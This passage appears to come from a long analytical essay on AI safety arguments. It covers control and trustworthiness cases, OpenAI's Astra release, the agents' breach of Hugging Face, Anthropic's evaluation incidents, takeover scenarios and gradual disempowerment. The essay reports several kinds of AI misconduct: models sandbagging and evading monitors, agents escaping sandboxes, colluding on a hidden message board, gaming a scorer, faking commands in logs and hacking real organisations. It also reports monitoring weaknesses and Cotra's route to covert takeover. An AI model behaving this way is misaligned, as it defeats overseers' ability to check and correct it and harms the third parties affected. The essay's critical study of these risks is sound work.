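If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 99% chance of being noticed, the risk is 1%. If the chance of being noticed falls to 9%, the risk rises to 10%, because the AI gets ten attempts on average. An AI that gets better only at avoiding notice therefore becomes more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts are not independent, because an AI may learn from the ones nobody notices.

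### Trustworthiness and deference

A trustworthiness argument claims that the AI would not cause a catastrophe even if it could:

1. Evaluators have tested the AI in a wide range of situations, and it behaved well wherever they could judge its behaviour reliably.
2. It will keep behaving this way in use.
3. So it won't cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion doesn't mention the AI's capability relative to its overseers, just as an accountant's honesty doesn't depend on the auditor's skill. The evidence for the conclusion may depend on relative capability, though, because premise 1 covers only behaviour that evaluators can judge. If developers test an AI on tasks they can grade and then ask it for a thousand pages of technical research, they are relying on its good behaviour to carry over to work they can't check. The larger the capability gap, the more such work there will be. An AI might also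 behave well in tests because it is waiting for an opportunity, as in the takeover argument.

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways to rule this out, two of which treat the gap very differently. One is to show that the AI lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour, such as knowing enough about its situation to realise that it should hide its goals. This is another inability argument, and it is hard to prove for the same reason. The other is to find the AI's beliefs in its internal workings and check that it considers its own actions harmless. That could work for a very capable AI, because the AI supplies the judgement that its overseers lack. But Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs.

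Deference arguments accept that people may be unable to evaluate the evidence themselves:

1. AI advisers can judge the safety of other AI systems at least as well as people can.
2. The advisers report their best judgement honestly.
3. They judge this system to be safe.
4. So it is probably safe.

This safety argument fails if the overseers are more capable than the AI advisers at judging safety, because Premise 1 requires a capability gap of zero or more. Clymer and colleagues think people could easily verify the advisers' competence by watching them work. That seems right for questions people can answer themselves, but less so for harder ones, where they need advice most. Premise 2 is that the advisers are trustworthy, and it has the same weaknesses as other claims of trustworthiness. One proposed remedy is to have trusted AIs develop slightly more capable ones, step by step. As with the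 chains of overseers in the previous section, every step has to succeed.

### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. At this level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

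This is close to an absolute threshold, although what counts as "well-protected" will change as defences improve. It serves a different purpose from the threshold in an inability argument. Once Astra had crossed it, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious cyberattacks, and the company strengthened its safeguards instead.

Other developers have used thresholds or general risk standards to decide when they need a further argument or review. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies in 2025, Google DeepMind has governance bodies review its response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels, but did not specify whether the case should rest on control, trustworthiness or both. Anthropic has since rewritten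 the policy.

OpenAI's case for Astra uses both alignment, which the company calls its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring, which it describes as an additional layer. Its evidence for alignment includes a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

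OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

These results directly weaken the control argument. They also make it harder to show that Astra lacks a particular ability, since a low test score might be deliberate. They may also weaken the evidence for trustworthiness. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, some of the improvement over Sol could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

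OpenAI replies that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. This is a fair point about Astra's normal behavior, but a control argument has to hold even if the AI wants to cause harm, so these are the tests that matter for it.

OpenAI says it is still investigating the decline and needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by analysts at Futurum Group, paraphrases the company as saying it won't tolerate any further decline without new ways to verify alignment. That would be a stopping condition based on what overseers can detect rather than on what the AI can do.

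### Safety cases for training

An AI can also cause harm before its release. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them hard to apply as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

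The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use. The guidelines recommend a monitoring system that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting specific thresholds that block progress.

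Setting a threshold for how often a model recognises tests is an attempt to support a claim about the AI's abilities relative to its evaluators' with a claim about the AI alone. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the AI knows when its evaluators are watching. A developer can measure how often a model shows this knowledge more easily than whether it is fooling anyone. But the measurement could miss a model that hides what it knows, so the argument still depends partly on how the AI's abilities compare with its evaluators'.

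OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) openly states the relative premise that, as model capabilities accelerate, the company's ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead". During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and other controls become more important. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from control to trustworthiness as models became more capable over the years. OpenAI now makes part of this move while developing each model.

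OpenAI tests its containment with teams of its own strongest models. This helps with the problem of finding testers as capable as the AI, but only if the models try their best. Astra can underperform without being detected, at least when told to, which suggests that OpenAI can't always be sure they do.

OpenAI also argues that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons, but a growing capability gap could weaken them all at once, because a more capable model may be harder to contain and monitor, and better at passing alignment tests it should fail.

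### What OpenAI did when its premises failed

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after finding that a premise was false or doubtful. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of the model had revealed failures that existing tests missed. OpenAI built new tests and safeguards, then restored limited access.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. After determining that Astra models might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI left a significant number of workloads paused until they could meet a higher security standard. The hold on the largest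 run depended on evidence of trustworthiness, while the pause on these workloads depended on a capability threshold.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems explains that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. thezvi thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a very large improvement if developers fully implemented them, but didn't know whether they would be enough.

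This record is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop even when it loses a lot by doing so. But in each case its staff had noticed a problem or knew that they lacked evidence. A rule to stop when tests reveal a failure offers much less protection if the AI is capable enough to pass the tests even when it is unsafe.

### Proposals to limit the gap itself

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits on AI capability. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that developers would commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to pN, its perplexity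 is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pN)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki's proposal pairs an absolute threshold for the AI with another for its overseers. If developers choose both well, they can limit the capability gap without measuring it. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

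Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, as people's own capabilities grow. They warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. If they are right, a trustworthiness argument based only on the system's design is not enough when the capability gap is very large.

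Perplexity is an incomplete measure for this purpose, because a model's skill at predicting text may not match its skill at concealing something from an overseer. OpenAI, for example, hopes to give GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further reinforcement learning and use it in future products, which suggests that the company doesn't consider the base model itself the problem. Pachocki's published figures track pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, so a limit on them could miss what later training adds. The proposals also include other evaluations, and Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

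### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that measures like these may be harmful even if they work for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would fall anyway, but from higher up. Applied to AI, the argument is:

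1. Safety measures will eventually fail.
2. The more powerful AI is when they first fail, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't adopt safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle with a highly implausible conclusion and challenge readers to decide which premise to reject. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

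Suppose, for example, that a failure in the first generation of AI would do 1 unit of damage, and that the damage from a failure doubles with every generation. If each generation has the same chance h of failing, the expected damage of the first failure is h / (2h − 1) when h is above one half.

| Chance of failure per generation | Average generation of first failure | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
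| 70% | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 51% | 2.0 | 25.5 |

Reducing the chance of failure delays failure only slightly but greatly increases the expected damage. If the chance is 50% or lower, the expected damage has no limit.

The natural reply is that delay gives people time and knowledge, so the chance of failure may fall. Suppose it starts at 10% and falls by 60% with each generation. The chance that a failure ever happens is then only about 16%, so premise 1 is false, and the expected damage is about 0.44. If the chance falls by only 40% per generation, the chance of ever failing is still below 25%, but expected damage again grows without limit. The reply therefore works only if safety improves faster than the danger grows. This is much like the race between oversight and capability in the model by Li and colleagues.

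Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this reply and doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Safety measures rely on people, such as regulators and programmers, whose reliability has a practical limit. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that causing damage does not. Using AI to improve safety might let it keep pace with the danger, but random fluctuations would sometimes put the danger ahead. This last point is meant to hold even if AI systems and their overseers are equally capable, but it would be much weaker if the overseers had a large, lasting lead.

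The damage in the example can't keep doubling forever, either. Cappelen and colleagues note that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that, further delay can't make a failure worse, but it still gives people more time to prevent one.

They also consider the reply that a serious first failure would teach people how to prevent later ones. But people can learn from much smaller incidents. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in 2026 in response to incidents that fell far short of 10,000 deaths, the threshold for a failure under this definition, so it learned from them before any failure had occurred. This supports the claim that delay brings knowledge, though it doesn't show that the knowledge will come quickly enough.

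Premise 3 is also false for some safety measures. Cancelling a model's release, or limiting how far AI can surpass people, is closer to persuading the climber to stop than to giving her chalk, which helps her go higher. The argument has more force against a safety case that wrongly persuades a developer to continue.

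## Threat arguments based on numbers, speed and unwatched access

The classic takeover argument assumes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over everyone who would resist it. Other threat arguments start from much less capable systems. An AI no smarter than a person might still be dangerous if hundreds of millions of copies were running, or if it had access to something important while nobody was watching.

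### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky made the case from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems might turn against people and asks only whether they would win if they did. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer will build an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.
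2. Running this AI costs far less than training it, so the developer can immediately run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies will earn money and do research that pays for more copies, until they rival humanity in numbers and resources.
4. They will coordinate with each other against people.
5. They will find somewhere to run where people can't switch them off.
6. A population like this could defeat humanity.

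For premise 5, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

Premise 2 depends on a calculation. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI of this kind. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train it and 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for

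10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

This equals running 317 million copies for one year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That would be about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times its central estimate of the computing available in 2036, the date he assumes. Changing either input by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor:

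| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give more copies than his, because under them this kind of AI arrives later. The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training takes. If the developer's chips completed training in three months, they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

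By 2026, the amount of computing needed to run an AI no longer looks constant, because models can now reason at length before they act, and more reasoning takes more computing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mainly responsible for that July's breach were using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. If an AI matches a skilled person only when it reasons ten times as much, the same computing supports a tenth as many workers. "Hundreds of millions" is therefore one point in a wide range, although even 3 million tireless specialists would be a very large workforce for one company.

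### From individuals to populations

In his first premise, Karnofsky assumes that one AI is about as capable as one person. His conclusion still depends on a gap between populations, since he writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Premise 6 would fail if people had enough loyal AI systems to match the hostile ones.

Karnofsky's argument is better in some ways because it relies on numbers. Grace objected that one genius can't match what a whole society knows and does, but Karnofsky's AIs are numerous enough to form a society. People can also count chips and copies more easily than they can measure how far an AI's intelligence exceeds theirs.

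But the AIs start out heavily outnumbered, at 317 million against 5 billion. They would have to double four times to match that number, and people would have to keep supplying hardware throughout. The argument therefore relies much more on the growth in premise 3 than on the initial estimate.

The argument also relies on coordination, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. He considers the objection that rival companies and governments would balance each other's AI systems, and replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs worked together against people. As in other scenarios where several systems take over, this leaves open why the AIs would side with each other and not with people.

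Premise 5 again depends on a capability gap between the AIs and their overseers. Karnofsky thinks security holes are so common that reasonably competent people can find many of them, so AIs would need only that level of skill to find them, however skilled their overseers were. Running a secret headquarters on a company's servers is harder, because the AIs would have to keep fooling the staff. Overseers who were good enough at security would find the AIs if they looked.

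In his view, running only a few copies wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto other people's computers and would face little competition for them.

### Oversight that nobody carries out

Overseers don't always look, however, and a threat argument can be built on that alone:

1. An AI has access to something it could use to do serious harm, and enough skill to use it.
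2. It will sometimes use this access in ways that nobody authorised.
3. On some of these occasions, nobody will be watching, or whoever is watching won't act in time.
4. So it will sometimes do serious harm.

The argument has no premise comparing the AI's ability with the overseer's. Its conclusion follows even if the overseer is far more capable, because expertise doesn't help an overseer who isn't watching.

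*Measuring AI R&D Automation* provides terms for this problem. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. This is a different quantity from the capability gap, and it has two parts:

needed − achieved = (needed − capacity) + (capacity − achieved)

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a day that someone should review. A company's staff could properly review 600 but review only 200. Of the 800 unreviewed changes, 400 exceed the staff's capacity, and the staff could have reviewed the other 400. Better reviewers or tools would reduce the first 400, but the company would still need to use its existing reviewers fully to clear the rest.

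Automating AI research can widen the oversight gap because AI systems produce more work to review, some of their results may be harder to understand, and a company with fewer employees has fewer people to check the work. Automation can also make oversight easier, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees wouldn't accept.

Assigning someone to watch an AI system isn't enough either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

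### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

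The agents were trying to get a good score. They had already found a way to cheat on the test but believed the automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Most of the agents that explained why they joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't help them.

OpenAI blames a habit of cheating that training had rewarded, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198.

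OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on them.

| Date | What the agents were doing | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| June 27 | Using administrator access to a shared internal service | An alert led staff to the test, and they let it continue |
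| July 5 | Had overloaded the service until it failed | Staff repaired it, but the leaders of the response didn't grasp the significance of the message board |
| July 11–13 | Breaking into Hugging Face | Monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| July 17 | Targeting OpenAI's own systems | Staff asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
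| July 19–20 | Gained administrator control of a research cluster | An alert led staff to investigate and connect the agents with the breach |

OpenAI thus made the connection nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

The escape took real ability. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown security flaws. Many people who oversee AI systems couldn't find such flaws, so the agents were more skilled than these overseers at cybersecurity. An argument that blames the breach only on carelessness leaves out this gap in skill.

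The agents needed much less capability to go unnoticed. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found that they wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to trick the scorer. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since studied the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. The outside investigation can't confirm OpenAI's claim because it didn't cover safeguards. Even an alert might not have been enough, because staff had received one in June and let the test continue.

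The breach also bears on Karnofsky's premise that AIs would coordinate. Hundreds of agents divided up the work without being told to, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the others. This is good evidence that copies of a model can cooperate on a shared aim, but weaker evidence that rival companies' systems can, since one internal model did most of the work and the agents had similar tasks. Some agents refused to take part, and others got in each other's way.

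### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, so Anthropic had missed the break-ins for up to three months. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

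In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious code that the model had published ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Its task was to break into a fictional target, and it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. It used only basic techniques. The breaches therefore needed an open connection and nobody checking the logs. Claude did not have to outthink its overseers, and it needed far less cyber skill than the escape at OpenAI required.

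The case also shows how a large number of runs makes oversight harder. There was about one incident for every 47,000 runs, so someone who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have found nothing wrong. Reading every transcript, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work. Yet Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after it began its review. In the terms of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, it had the capacity to find them but hadn't used it before then.

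A more capable AI might be less likely to cause this kind of accident. Of the three models involved, the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise. The newest realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

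### The argument from human frailty

If carelessness is the problem, people might do better to work on carelessness than on superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this view from articles and interviews and calls it the argument from human frailty:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
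3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to devote significant resources to takeover by a superintelligence.
5. So there is little need to devote significant resources to it.

The paper accepts that reducing familiar human failings would prevent many serious harms, but it rejects the conclusion because people can work on both problems and may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most. It also doubts premise 1, because work by researchers who each act sensibly could become dangerous when others combine it. A defender could call that a collective frailty, but if every harm from technology counts as frailty, premise 1 becomes trivial and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

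The paper's definition of "frailty" also includes a capability gap, because it covers limited knowledge, imperfect reasoning and lack of speed as well as recklessness and malice. Under this definition, being less intelligent than a superintelligence is a frailty. Premise 1 is then compatible with the classic takeover argument, and premise 2 is doubtful because people can't become superintelligent by being more careful. If frailty means only carelessness and malice, premise 1 assumes that careful and well-meaning people could always control a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

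The incidents of 2026 only partly support the argument. More care would probably have prevented Anthropic's. More care at OpenAI would have led to earlier detection, but the company's testing had missed the flaws that let the agents out.

### Whether such failures are recoverable

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that nothing irreversible happened. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. OpenAI then stopped the tests, shut down the models and rebuilt the affected systems, and it reports no effect on its customers' data. In 2016, the technology executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the idea of AI causing human extinction by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, which is what people did in July 2026. Schmidt has since expressed concern about existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

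They took nine days, though, and how much damage an AI can do in that time depends on its speed. The agents developed their general method of cheating within four hours. After one of them found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would leave the agents much less time if the alert comes early. To show how a breach could become a catastrophe, a threat argument based on speed needs an example of something irreversible that an AI could do before anyone stops it, and these incidents don't include one.

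Karnofsky expected scattered incidents that wouldn't lead the world to stop using AI. He compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people who have mostly avoided hopeless attacks quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. The incidents fit his prediction, but they would also fit a world in which AI systems never rebel.

Cotra, who was one of the investigators and whose figures Karnofsky used, gives the best reply to the sceptic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she argues that the next incident may not give such a clear warning. The agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, but they were developing ways to falsify the records that people would read. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The fakes that investigators found were small, fairly obvious tests, but Cotra says it is hard to rule out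 more extensive ones, which might be harder to detect.

She thinks that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. It might then compromise the monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company. Her impression is that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident is "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. One reader listed ways in which AIs might seize power, including a robot coup and nuclear threats, and thought that most wouldn't be available so soon. Another took her six-month forecast to cover only the first step, the hidden operation.

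Her scenario also changes the argument. An AI can break into a company while nobody is watching, but to stay there after an investigation begins, it has to hide from people who are searching for it. Whether it can hide depends on the capability gap, unless the company has come to rely on the compromised systems to do the searching. In that case, the staff may find nothing even if they are better investigators than the AI, because they no longer search themselves.

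## Threat arguments based on gradual replacement of people

In some threat arguments, companies and governments hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose influence because nobody needs them any more. No AI hides, breaks in or rebels, so none has to outwit people searching for it, as an AI hiding inside a company would. Christiano described a slow loss of influence in *What failure looks like*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later developed a fuller argument for one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

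### The argument in six claims

1. Large social systems, such as the economy, culture and states, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
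4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A rich industry can buy political influence, for example.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues count the last outcome as an existential catastrophe. Most of their argument depends on the second claim. They think people underrate this unintended influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

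### From cheaper labour to lost influence

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A café serves people coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because other businesses pay them to work. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI instead, and workers also lose the power to strike or to refuse a job in a harmful industry.

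Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Obedient machines would also carry out an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse.

The usual comparison is with rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or other resources than from their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is untrue of those two countries, which are monarchies where people live fairly well but have little say in government. Their example suggests that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may look after them without answering to them. Norway is a counterexample, although it was a stable democracy before it found oil and still needs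 its citizens' labour for most other things.

Competition makes replacement hard to refuse. AI can work without rest, and a company can copy it, which it can't do with an experienced employee. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people that don't apply to software. Suppose a cautious company keeps people in charge of its decisions and grows by 5% a year, while its rivals let AI make theirs and grow by 10%. After 30 years the cautious company is more than four times its original size, but its size relative to its rivals has fallen by three quarters.

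People could ask the state to tax AI and share out the proceeds. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing such a tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but warn that redistribution leaves people dependent on the state as it stops needing them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while total pay grows from 60 to 120. The same workers earn twice as much, but their share of output falls from 60% to 12%, so businesses have less reason to cater to them.

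Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food expensive even while entertainment becomes almost free.

Only absolute disempowerment threatens lives directly. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss as well, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about living standards could accept the forecast without calling it a catastrophe. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment also requires the prices of necessities to rise faster than incomes, because otherwise 12% of a much larger economy would buy plenty.

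### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually build up and weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that no longer trust anyone's account of events can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

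To see how harms accumulate, suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 20 units. Each year, AI-related harms lower this limit by 3 and repairs raise it by 2. After 15 years the limit is 5, and a shock of 6, which would have been minor at the start, destroys the society. But if people notice the decline and increase repairs to 3 a year, the limit stops falling. The argument therefore needs a reason why repairs won't keep up.

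Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that failures can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since those economies recovered.

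Her definition doesn't compare AI with its overseers, but parts of her example depend on other comparisons. The blackout, for instance, happens only if the attackers are better at breaking into power grids than the defenders are at protecting them. Kulveit and colleagues don't need an event like this, because in their version society might look prosperous throughout.

### Whether the capability gap is gone

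Even if the managers and officials who check AI systems were better than the systems at every task, a company would still replace its workers if AI were cheaper, and a rival that refused would lose business. The conclusion that AI will replace people therefore follows whether the AI is less capable than its overseers, equally capable, or far more capable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the competence of the AI involved as variable.

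A large capability gap would make gradual replacement worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee, and they worry that AI will write laws that citizens can't understand. These points strengthen the argument, but companies would replace workers even if the gap were small.

The argument still relies on machines being "more competitive" than people, but the people in this comparison are workers instead of overseers, and machines could be more competitive without being more able. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI widely to make songs, pictures and analysis because it is cheap and can tailor its output to each customer, even though it can't always match the best human work.

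Suppose a person completes a task for $5 and never fails, while an AI succeeds 70% of the time and costs $0.50 per attempt. If failures are obvious and each attempt is independent, the AI needs about 1.43 attempts per success on average, costing about $0.71. The person is better at the task but costs seven times as much.

Now suppose that someone has to check each of the AI's attempts, at a cost of c. A success then costs

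(0.50 + c) / 0.7

This reaches $5 when c is $3. The last column of the table shows how often the AI would have to succeed to match the person's price.

| Cost of each check | AI's cost per success at 70% | Success rate needed to match $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.71 | 10% |
| $1 | $2.14 | 30% |
| $2 | $3.57 | 50% |
| $3 | $5.00 | 70% |
| $4 | $6.43 | 90% |

If the company also has to check the person's work, the AI stays cheaper until a check costs $10, when both cost $15. The AI might also fail at the same hard cases every time, which would make retrying pointless. The company could then let the AI try once and pass its failures to a person. This costs $2 plus the check, so it is cheaper than the person's $5 if the check costs less than $3, but people still do 30% of the work.

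Companies can also skip the checks. If an unnoticed failure costs the company D, using the AI once costs $0.50 + 0.3D on average, which is less than $5 whenever D is below $15. When most of the harm falls on customers or the public, D may be small even though the total damage is large.

Better overseers may speed up the replacement of people by AI. An overseer who can spot an AI's failures quickly spends less time on each check, which lowers the cost of using the AI instead of a person. Narrowing the capability gap between AI systems and their overseers weakens arguments about hidden sabotage, but it may strengthen the argument about gradual replacement.

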